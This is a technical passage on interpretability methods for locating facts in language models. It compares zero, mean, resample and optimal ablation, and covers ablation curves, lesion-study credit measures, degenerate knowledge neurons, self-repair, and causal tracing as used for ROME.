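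Replacing a part's output with its value from a counterfactual prompt can miss parts that carry the relation, even with several pairs of prompts. Suppose one pair asks for the capitals of France and Italy and another asks for the languages of Japan and Kenya. A part that carries the relation has the same output for both prompts in a pair, so swapping the outputs has no effect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer mean ablation, which detects such parts because it replaces their output with the average over all the prompts. Counterfactual prompts also have to line up token by token. If France is one token and New Zealand is two, every later position is off by one, and the replacement values come from the wrong words.

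An optimal constant can retain the fact in full. If the researcher fits it to a single prompt x, the best choice is the part's original output, a = A(x), so the model behaves exactly as before and the gap is zero. The constant is technically independent of the prompt, because there is only one prompt. In the two-part network, constants of 3 for A and 3 for B sum to 6, so the model outputs "Paris" even with both parts ablated, and a researcher might conclude that no erasing set exists. Fitting the constant to many paraphrases of the same question has the same flaw.

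Fitting to facts with different answers prevents this. Suppose half of the prompts are about Italy, where each part outputs 0 and the model should not say "Paris". If the researcher ablates only A, any constant from 1 up to but not including 6 keeps the model right on both countries, because B's output still differs between them. If the researcher ablates both parts, the sum is the same on every prompt, so the model is right on only half of them. Optimal ablation now leads to the same conclusion as mean ablation, that either part is enough and the researcher must ablate both to erase the fact.

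When a researcher ablates many parts at once, the replacement constants contain many more numbers to adjust. One constant for every head and feed-forward block in GPT-2 small amounts to 18,432 adjustable numbers at each position, even with each head's output in its compact 64-number form. These constants can't identify the prompt by themselves, but they may redirect information from the remaining parts, so the researcher should fit them on one set of facts and measure the result on another.

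### Replacements that an edit can carry out

A developer who removes a fact has to change the weights once, and the new weights apply to every prompt. Only some replacements correspond to such a change.

Zero ablation is the easiest, because setting the weights of a neuron's output vector to zero silences the neuron on every prompt. For mean or optimal ablation, the developer also adds a constant to the layer's bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds for every input. Li and Janson note that some methods for shrinking networks already do something like this. Models without bias terms, such as the Llama models, would need one added. A single bias is the same at every token position, so it can't supply a different mean for each.

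A fixed bias cannot reproduce resample ablation, because the replacement changes with each draw. The developer could keep one draw permanently, but the replacement would then be a constant. Counterfactual ablation generally requires running the model on a second prompt to get the value to insert. Both methods can help locate a fact, but neither predicts exactly what a particular edit will do.

Zero ablation exactly reproduces an edit that sets a part's output to zero, but it can still be a poor measure of information. In the two-part network, setting A's output to zero reduces the sum on the French prompt to 5, and the model stops outputting "Paris". But B still outputs 5 for France and only 0 or 4 for the reference prompts. Adding 1 to the sum on every prompt would restore "Paris", even though that constant contains no information about France. The edit therefore stops the model from outputting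 "Paris" without removing the information needed to produce it, and a little further training could raise the sum by accident.

*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation to test the effect of turning off a group of attention heads completely. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the group under complete removal. Mean ablation had been uninformative because it reduced performance from about 60 to about 50 for both groups being compared.

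Developers who want a smaller model try to keep a behavior while removing everything else. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for this purpose because the pruned model had to retain more parts to perform well. If some of those parts only supply a usual level of output, counting all the retained parts would overstate how widely the information is distributed.

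The choice matters less when the parts are individual weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced damaged weights with zero or with the average of the whole matrix, the row or the column. The matrix-wide average had nearly the same effect as zero because it was much smaller than the weights it replaced. The median difference in divergence was 0.008 on a logarithmic scale (about 2%). The differences from zeroing were larger for row and column averages, at 0.070 (roughly 17%) and 0.190 (roughly 55%). But setting weights to zero may still move a neuron's output far from its usual level, so the problem of the missing background remains.

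### Known circuits under different methods

A circuit is a set of parts, or of connections between them, that researchers have identified as the mechanism for some task. To test whether a circuit is sufficient for the task, they usually ablate everything outside it and check how much of the original behavior remains. Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits and found that their scores on this test depended heavily on the details of the ablation.

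The score for the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small is the share of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that the circuit preserves. The original researchers obtained 87% by mean-ablating whole parts at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues found that resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and the difference was clear for whole parts. Ablating at every position also lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole parts raised it, in one version to a median well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using more prompts to compute the mean also raised the score.

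The score also depended on how the results were averaged. Suppose the full model scores the right name higher by 1 point on one prompt and 9 on another, while the circuit scores it higher by 2 and 6. Averaging the points before dividing gives 4/5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 200% and 67%, gives 133%. For the GPT-2 circuit, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages produced substantially higher scores.

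Of the circuits Miller and colleagues retested, the one for athletes' sports is closest to a stored fact. Pythia 2.8B, an open model, completes prompts such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of", and an answer counts as correct if the model assigns the right sport the highest probability among football, baseball and basketball. When every part was replaced by its mean activation, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When every part was resampled, it was right 0% of the time, because each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. With only the circuit left intact, the model also scored 0% under resampling, but far higher under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues do not regard this as a refutation, because the original researchers were looking for where recall happens, not for a complete circuit.

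A score of 0% can therefore be misleading. A model that has only lost the information should still be right a third of the time by chance. If it is never right, it is receiving a signal for the wrong sport that the circuit's contribution is too weak to overcome. The score does not separate the effect of this signal from the effect of losing the information.

Later studies found similar problems when they compared circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the usual score favored the wrong circuit in a pair of equal size, meaning the one that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. For circuits found by four automatic methods in pretrained language models, this happened in 18.0% of pairs with resampling, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. In a separate test on randomly altered versions of a known circuit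 for comparing years, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation.

The comparison is biased toward resampling because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Zero ablation was not always the worst choice either. When they compared the known circuit for indirect object identification with altered versions of it, the worse circuit scored higher in 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation. They also selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected 96 of the errors, including 49 of the 50 from resampling, so values from real prompts can also distort a comparison.

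Results in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) suggest that circuits become more sensitive to the choice of replacement as more connections are ablated. The paper uses counterfactual replacements to search for small circuits. With mean ablation instead, two circuits for completing computer code scored 0.00, while a third still scored 0.92. If sensitivity does grow this way, the choice of replacement affects measurements of spread more than measurements of redundancy. Testing whether a small set of parts is sufficient means replacing nearly the whole network, while testing whether removing a small set erases the fact means replacing only a few parts.

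### When the methods agree

Other experiments have found that the choice of replacement makes little difference. Li and Subramani (2026) made the broadest check in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They then ablated each circuit twice for each of the six tasks, replacing it once with zero and once with the mean over altered prompts from that task, and measured the fall in accuracy. This gave 180 pairs of results for each method of finding circuits.

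The drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks. For circuits made of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on which of two search methods Li and Subramani used to find the circuit. Their main conclusions held under both ablations. For example, circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but more so under mean ablation. With one search method, mean-ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 36.1 percentage points more than mean-ablating another task's circuit. Under zero ablation, the difference was 29.4 points.

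A high correlation means that the two methods rank the effects similarly, but they can still give different counts of sufficient or erasing parts. If mean ablation always caused half the drop in accuracy that zero ablation does, the correlation would be 1. But if zero-ablating a set of neurons reduced accuracy from 100% to 40%, mean-ablating it would reduce accuracy only to 70%, so with a pass mark of 50%, only zero ablation would erase the behavior. Li and Subramani measured accuracy on whole tasks, such as addition and science questions, and the methods may differ more on a single fact.

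Zero and mean ablation sometimes agree because, for one thing, some parts have an average output near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two ablations on units involved in grammar. In models from five families whose average activations were within about 0.0001 of zero, the correlations were between 0.988 and 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Li and Janson's comparison and much of the work by Miller and colleagues used GPT-2, so their results may overstate how much the choice between zero and the mean matters in other models. The use of GPT-2 would not explain the zero scores in *Circuit Condensation*, which came from newer Gemma and Llama models.

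Strong effects also tend to appear whichever replacement is used. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads of Llama 3.1 8B reduced arithmetic accuracy by 60.2 points with zero replacement and 55.4 points with mean replacement. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model learn from examples to add one to every sum. Zero, mean and matched-prompt replacements all eliminated this behavior. The choice of replacement is most likely to change the verdict when a result is close to the pass mark, as it is for A and B.

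### A rule for choosing and reporting

The replacement should depend on the purpose of the experiment. To predict the effect of an edit, a researcher should use the value that the edit will put in place, which is often zero. To find out which parts carry information about a fact, it is better to use the part's mean value over prompts with other subjects and answers, or an optimal constant fitted to such prompts and tested on new ones. Values from matched counterfactual prompts suit narrower questions, such as what makes the model say "Paris" rather than "Rome".

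The researcher should then check the result with a second replacement method, chosen to suit the claim. If the claim is that ablating a set of parts erases a fact, the second method should be a gentle one, such as an optimal constant, in case the first merely disrupted the network. If the claim is that a set of parts is sufficient, a harsher replacement such as zero is the better check, in case the first left part of the fact in place. Even if the result holds, later layers may have compensated for a removed part, which can hide its loss under any of these methods.

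*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the score and the reference prompts unstated. A report should state all three, along with the token positions, the number of random draws, and the score with every part ablated. It should also give the counts for each replacement method separately instead of averaging them. For the two-part network, an adequate report would read: "With zero ablation, the smallest erasing set has one part and the smallest sufficient set has two. With mean ablation over prompts about other subjects, the smallest erasing set has two parts and the smallest sufficient set has one. Ablating both parts erases the fact with either method."

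## Removing parts in sequence and in groups

Ablating one part of a network tests recall of a fact without that part, but not without two or ten parts. A researcher can test the effect of removing several parts by ablating more and more of them and plotting recall after each step, which gives an ablation curve. If the curve stays flat and then drops, the model may hold several copies of the fact. But the curve can also have this shape if recall weakens somewhat before the score falls, or if later parts of the network change their output when an earlier part is missing.

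### Drawing an ablation curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the intact model on the fact and on the control facts.
2. Ablate each part by itself, and rank the parts by how far the score for the fact falls.
3. Ablate the top part, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. Record the scores for the fact and the controls each time.
4. Repeat step 3 many times with the parts in random order.

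The ranking in step 2 describes the intact network, so it may no longer hold once the first part is removed. A more careful researcher measures the remaining parts again after every removal. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a fixed ranking takes 144 single ablations and about as many cumulative ones, while re-ranking takes 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 ablations. For the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, re-ranking would take almost 100 billion, so a researcher has to remove neurons in batches or estimate their effects.

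If the network stops giving "Rome" as the capital of Italy before it stops giving "Paris" as the capital of France, the curve reflects more general damage. Removing parts in random orders shows how much harm losing any group of the same size would do.

Averaging recall over random removal orders can hide what happens in each order. Suppose one of ten parts stores the fact and the other nine are idle. In every order, recall is perfect until that part is removed and zero afterwards. The drop is equally likely to come at any of the ten steps, so the average over many orders is a straight line, the same as if each part held a tenth of the fact. The ranked curve falls to zero at the first step.

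A curve also gives upper limits on redundancy and spread. For redundancy, if the fact disappears after r removals, the smallest erasing set has at most r parts. For spread, the researcher removes the least important parts first, and if the fact survives the loss of k parts out of n, the smallest sufficient set has at most n − k parts.

### Shapes and summaries

The three toy networks have different curves. The table also includes, for comparison, a network whose score equals the share of its parts that remain.

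| Network | None ablated | One | Two | Three | Area under the curve | Parts removed at half recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-of-three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Two-of-three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| One-of-three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |

The last two columns show common ways to reduce a curve to one number. To compute the area, the researcher joins the points with straight lines and scales the horizontal axis from 0 (nothing ablated) to 1 (everything ablated). Half recall is the first point where the score falls to half its original value or less. Both summaries are the same for the two-of-three network and the additive network, although the two-of-three network loses the fact all at once and the additive network loses it gradually.

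Averaging over facts causes a similar confusion. With 300 facts, 100 for each of the three toy networks, average recall after zero, one, two and three removals is 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This is the additive curve, even though no single fact declines gradually. It is better to plot the facts separately, or at least to report how many drop suddenly.

Another weakness of the area is that it depends on how many irrelevant parts the researcher includes. If the one-of-three network also had 97 idle parts, the ranked curve would still fall to zero after three removals, but the area would shrink from 0.83 to 0.025. The number of parts removed at half recall would still be three.

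### What removing one part at a time misses

Ranking parts by their individual effects works badly when the fact is stored redundantly. Suppose A and B each hold a complete copy and eight other parts do nothing. Ablating any one of the ten has no effect, so the ranking is arbitrary, and removing parts in an arbitrary order takes 7.3 removals on average to reach both copies. Re-ranking after each removal reduces the average to 4.7, because once one copy is gone, the other ranks first. Ablating each of the 45 possible pairs would show that two removals are enough, since removing A and B together erases the fact.

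What group removal adds is the interaction between parts:

interaction(A, B) = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

If either part can supply the fact, ablating both has an effect of 1 and ablating either alone has an effect of 0, so the interaction is +1. If the fact needs both parts, all three effects are 1 and the interaction is −1. If each part contributes half the score, the interaction is 0. Testing pairs can still miss redundancy. In the one-of-three network, every pair has an interaction of 0, and only ablating all three parts has an effect. Checking every larger group is impractical even in GPT-2 small.

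Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid most of that search. They ablate a group of parts that seems to do the job, then measure how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining part. They prove that the change equals the sum of the part's interactions of every order with the removed group, so the interactions needn't be computed one by one. They also prove that the intact network may not contain enough information to find a backup. In their construction, a dormant backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and the same single-ablation effect, but only the backup matters once the main group is removed.

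Gong and colleagues ran their main test on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, which does not involve stored facts but has eight documented backup heads. After ablating the three main heads, they ranked the other 141. A random backup head ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead ablated other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, so a researcher who ablates the wrong group first may miss them.

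### Lesion studies and credit

Neuroscientists met this problem long before language models, when studying lesions (damage to or removal of part of a nervous system). In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a network of ten artificial neurons with deliberate redundancy. Lesioning the neurons one at a time missed three of the important ones. Scoring neurons by how well their activity correlated with good performance was no better, since it gave a high score to a neuron that had no effect.

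Their alternative was to lesion many combinations and fit a formula to the results. Let m be a list with 1 for each intact neuron and 0 for each lesioned one. The algorithm looks for a list of contributions c, which add up to 1 in size, and a function f that never decreases, such that

performance ≈ f(m · c),

where m · c is the total contribution of the intact neurons. From 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, it learned to predict performance on 230 test combinations with a correlation of 0.998.

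The contributions then give a localization index. For N neurons,

L = (standard deviation of the contributions) / √((N − 1)/N²).

L is 0 if all the neurons contribute equally and 1 if a single neuron contributes everything. For three neurons that contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, L is 0.26. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found values of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47 in three networks that had evolved to control simulated foraging agents. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues extended the approach and concluded that analyzing even simple nervous systems requires lesioning several elements at once.

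The index L is 0 for all three toy networks, because the parts in each network are interchangeable and each contributes one third. Only f reflects how redundant the networks are. It rises from 0 to 1 at one intact part in the one-of-three network, at two in the two-of-three network, and at three in the all-of-three network, so f is the ablation curve read from right to left. The index also depends on the number of idle neurons. Ten equal contributors give an L of 0 if they are the whole network, but about 0.32 if the network also contains a million idle neurons.

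In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. If the parts of a fully ablated network are restored one at a time, a part's Shapley value is how much the network improves when that part is restored, averaged over all possible orders. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005), Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues applied the method to yeast genes and to the neurons that guide a worm toward chemicals. They studied eight pairs of worm neurons, which have 256 possible combinations. They had data on 31 of these and predicted the rest. One pair had a negative value, so the worm would on average find the chemicals more easily without it.

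Shapley values do not measure redundancy either. In the network that needs all three parts, adding a part changes the score only if it is added last, which happens in a third of the orders. In the network that needs any one of the three, adding a part changes the score only if it is added first, which also happens in a third of the orders. The values always add up to the intact network's score, so three interchangeable parts must each get a third of it, however many of them the network needs.

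Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that does separate these cases. A part's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the part critical, so that the outcome depends on it. A part that never becomes critical has a responsibility of 0. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter is already critical and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change first, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the result as 1/6.

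In the all-of-three network, each part is critical from the start, so its responsibility is 1. In the two-of-three network, the researcher must first ablate one other part, so the responsibility is 1/2. In the one-of-three network, the researcher must first ablate two others, so it is 1/3. As in these examples, the highest responsibility of any part is always 1 divided by the size of the smallest erasing set if ablations are the only changes allowed. This is because the k parts ablated first form an erasing set together with the part they make critical, and every member of a smallest erasing set is critical once the others are gone.

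An experiment that only removes parts completely can miss the contribution of weaker parts. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes a voter who controls eight votes and another who controls three, all cast for the winner. The second voter has a responsibility of 1/2, because those three votes would decide the result if the first voter split the eight evenly. If the first voter could only give the winner all eight votes or take them all away, the second would never be critical, and their responsibility would be 0. Similarly, a weak part of a network may matter only when a strong one is partly suppressed.

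Equal scores may also reflect the researcher's ignorance. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, retells Tim Williamson's example of ten marksmen, one of whom has a live round, though nobody knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but the expected responsibility of each, which Chockler and Halpern call blame, is 1/10. The straight line that comes from averaging over random removal orders is also an average of this kind, and it can appear even when one part stores the whole fact.

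### Degenerate knowledge neurons

The most direct attempt to find copies of a fact by removing groups comes from work on "degenerate knowledge neurons". In biology, a system is degenerate if different structures can do the same job. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) first estimated which neurons influence a factual answer most. They then looked for pairs in which suppressing either neuron alone hardly changed the answer's probability but suppressing both lowered it a lot. They distinguish these neurons from plain spares because each may also help store other facts, which could be damaged if it were deleted.

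A fact may depend on groups of more than two neurons, so Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the search to groups of any size in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They treated two neurons in neighboring layers as close if the weight between them was large. They gradually raised the distance at which neurons count as connected, and kept the clusters that persisted over a wide range of distances and gave the answer a high probability when active. They then suppressed every possible subset of a fact's clusters and measured the drop in the answer's probability as a percentage of its original value.

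In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of the clusters lowered the probability by 9.32% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. The figures varied with the number of clusters:

| Clusters found for the fact | Average drop, some suppressed | Drop, all suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32% |
| 7 | 7.8% | 61% |

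Other ways of grouping the neurons gave a much smaller contrast. With k-means, a standard clustering method, the averages were 34.42% and 38.86%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can express a fact as long as one of its clusters is active.

One possible objection is that probability saturates. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.992 for the answer, and each of two clusters independently adds 2.48 to the log-odds. Suppressing one lowers the probability by about 8%, and suppressing both lowers it by about 53%. These drops match the figures for two clusters, even though this network has no backup. If the starting probability were 0.30, the same percentage drops would mean that the first suppression lowered the log-odds by 0.12 and the second by 0.84, so the clusters would be compensating for each other. The four-cluster result is harder to explain by saturation, because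 independent and equal contributions would produce it only from a starting probability of about 0.9999. Saturation could therefore account for some of the results but probably not all of them. Reporting the drops in log-odds would show how many it explains.

Even where the clusters do compensate for each other, they may not be separate copies of the fact. The rest of the network was intact, so all the clusters may rely on the same heads to bring in the subject or on the same late neurons to produce the word. If so, ablating that shared part alone would erase the fact, and the smallest erasing set would have one member regardless of the number of clusters. Suppressing every cluster also left an average of 44.40% of the original probability, a drop of 55.60%. Something outside the clusters must be supplying the remainder, whether that is further storage or the network's ability to predict the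 word from the prompt's wording.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that suppressing some neurons occasionally raised the probability of the right answer. They suggest that the remaining clusters compensate. If parts can change their behavior in response to an ablation, that could also explain a flat curve.

### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks in two ways. The direct effect is what a block's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything after it held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when the researchers ablate the block and let the later layers run as usual. They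 ablated each block by resampling, which replaces its output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, even though an ablation should also deprive later layers of useful input and so make the total effect at least as large. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention block of layer 18, for example, the attention block of layer 20 added more to the answer than before. They also found that some late feed-forward blocks, which normally push the top answer down, did so less when the ablation had already weakened it. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

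An invented example shows how the sum works. Suppose these are the contributions to the score for "Paris":

| | Intact | Attention block 18 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block 18 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Attention block 20 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Late feed-forward blocks | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Block 18 has a direct effect of 2.0 on the score for "Paris", but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, from 5.5 to 4.9. Later blocks restore the other 1.4, or 70%, with 0.8 coming from stronger attention and 0.6 from weaker suppression. If "Lyon" scores 4.5, "Paris" still ranks first. Without the changes in later blocks, "Paris" would have dropped to 3.5 and ranked below "Lyon".

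Only the 0.8 could come from a second store of the fact. The late feed-forward blocks only suppressed "Paris", and they suppressed it less when it had less support. In the Chinchilla model, attention accounted for more of the response to early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response was reduced suppression. At that layer, the compensation explained 92% of the variation in how later layers changed. The 70% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much of a fact the model stores twice.

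It is unclear why a model would learn to do this. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, the random disabling of units during training, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would make robustness useful.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

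self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and the score falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the contribution that was removed. Neither of the two mechanisms identified for it requires a copy of anything.

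The first is the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the network usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows. The change in the answer's score is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original score is 10, the lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.02, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling has offset nearly two-fifths of the loss without any head or neuron responding. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Rescaling matters less if the researcher measures the gap between two answers' scores, because it enlarges the rival's score too. If "Lyon" started at 8, the gap would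 fall from 2 to 1.53, a loss of 0.47 out of 0.5.

In the second mechanism, individual neurons stop suppressing the answer. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score for "Paris" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the other 0.7 is counted as self-repair. The last layer of Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of the cases tested, the strongest such neuron made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. The strongest neuron varied from prompt to prompt. In the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of the words examined.

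Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that nothing switches on when a part goes missing. They asked four models from different families whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of ablating these core neurons outright, they adjusted them by a dose λ, where +1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. They then measured the contribution of 81 later units, mostly chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. It followed a straight line:

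contribution = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units and negative for 52 of those, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. A counterweight with an own value of 0.2 and a γ of −0.5 would contribute −0.3 in the intact model and +0.2 with the core signal removed. A single ablation would show this as a rise of 0.5, which could look like a backup switching on even though the unit's linear response to the core signal had not changed. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in this task.

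The dose also measures the misleading signals that an ablation can insert. If a core neuron outputs 4 on true statements and 0 on false ones, setting it to zero on a true statement is a dose of −1 and produces twice the response that removing the signal would.

This is good evidence that what looks like a backup can be a permanent opposing force. But judging a statement is a different task from producing a missing object, and the linear relationship holds only within the normal range of the core neurons. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also suggests that the simplest account of backup, in which backup heads respond directly to the missing output, is incomplete. When the experimenters cut the output of retrieval heads only where it entered selected backup heads, the backup heads did not respond as they had to full ablation, so the trigger must reach them at least partly by another route.

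The same paper follows self-repair along an ablation curve. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and the suppression of the answer faded, with almost no suppression left by the tenth head. This limits how much fading suppression can compensate. In the example with "Paris", the late blocks start at −1.0, so they can restore at most 1.0 by dropping to zero. A curve that stays flat for this reason should steepen once the suppression is gone, and might look much like the curve of a network that has just lost its last copy of the fact.

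### Telling a second copy from compensation

By the definitions at the start, a fact that survives an ablation is redundant whatever the reason. To say that the model holds a second copy, a researcher has to show more, namely that some other part can supply the object from its own weights. Four explanations of a flat curve make different predictions about what happens after ablating part A:

| Explanation | Other part's contribution before → after | Answer if later parts are frozen at their intact outputs | Can the other part supply the fact without A? |
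|---|---|---|---|
| Active copy | Positive → unchanged | Kept | Yes |
| Dormant backup with its own copy | Near zero → positive | Lost | Yes |
| Released suppression | Negative → nearer zero | Lost | No |
| Score with room to spare | Positive → unchanged | Kept | Not by itself |

In the freezing test in the third column, the researcher runs the intact model, records the outputs of the later parts, then ablates A while forcing those parts to give the recorded outputs. If the answer survives, it did not depend on the later parts reacting to the ablation. Gong and colleagues used a version of this test in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads at their intact outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57, so their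 reaction had helped preserve the preference. Freezing the rescaling step as well removes the purely arithmetical part of self-repair.

Freezing can't distinguish a dormant backup from released suppression, since both involve a reaction. To tell them apart, the researcher can use the sufficiency test in the last column, ablating A and every other suspected route, keeping the candidate and whatever machinery it shares with A, and prompting the model about several countries. A part with its own copy of the facts should still lead to "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, while a counterweight has nothing left to oppose and should favor neither. The researcher can also vary the strength of A in small steps. A proportional response suggests a standing connection, while a sudden jump suggests a part that switches on.

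Each test also needs a control for general disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* gives an example from an image network. It compares ablations with random changes of the same size at the same place, and finds that compensation depends on what the removed blocks had computed, not on the size of the change.

A developer who wants to delete the fact can leave a counterweight in place, since it can't produce the answer, but has to remove a dormant backup, which can produce it once other parts are gone.

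## Causal tracing and how widely its effects spread

In an ablation experiment, the researcher damages a model that can produce the fact. In causal tracing, the researcher instead garbles the subject in the prompt so that the model loses the answer, then repairs one place in the network at a time and measures how much each repair brings the answer back. This gives a number for every layer and token, but how widely distributed the fact appears depends on how the researcher garbles the subject and how many layers each repair covers.

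### The three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the method to find where GPT models recall facts. They take a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its internal values at every token and layer.
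2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean value at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

They then compare the probability of the right answer across the runs:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

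indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.80 and the indirect effect is 0.40, so the restoration recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. Many later studies report this fraction, which makes models with different starting probabilities easier to compare.

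Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and repeated each run with ten noise samples. With noise of only one standard deviation, the answer's probability hardly fell, which left too small a gap to measure. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise only slightly weaker than the original level may let the model recover the right completion by itself.

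The first results came from 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) predicts correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the original activations raised it most at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers. Restoring the residual stream at that token in layer 15 raised the answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the total effect.

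To find out what produced the effect at the subject's name, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of the feed-forward and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. The feed-forward blocks then had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. They also restored the residual stream while holding the feed-forward blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Repairs in the lowest layers stopped working, but repairs in higher layers still worked, so the low-layer repairs must have depended on the feed-forward blocks in between.

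Meng et al. (2022) proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take an encoding of the subject as input and output stored information about it, which attention in later layers then copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle blocks could store a given fact equally well. They therefore built ROME, which replaces a fact by changing a single weight matrix in one feed-forward block.

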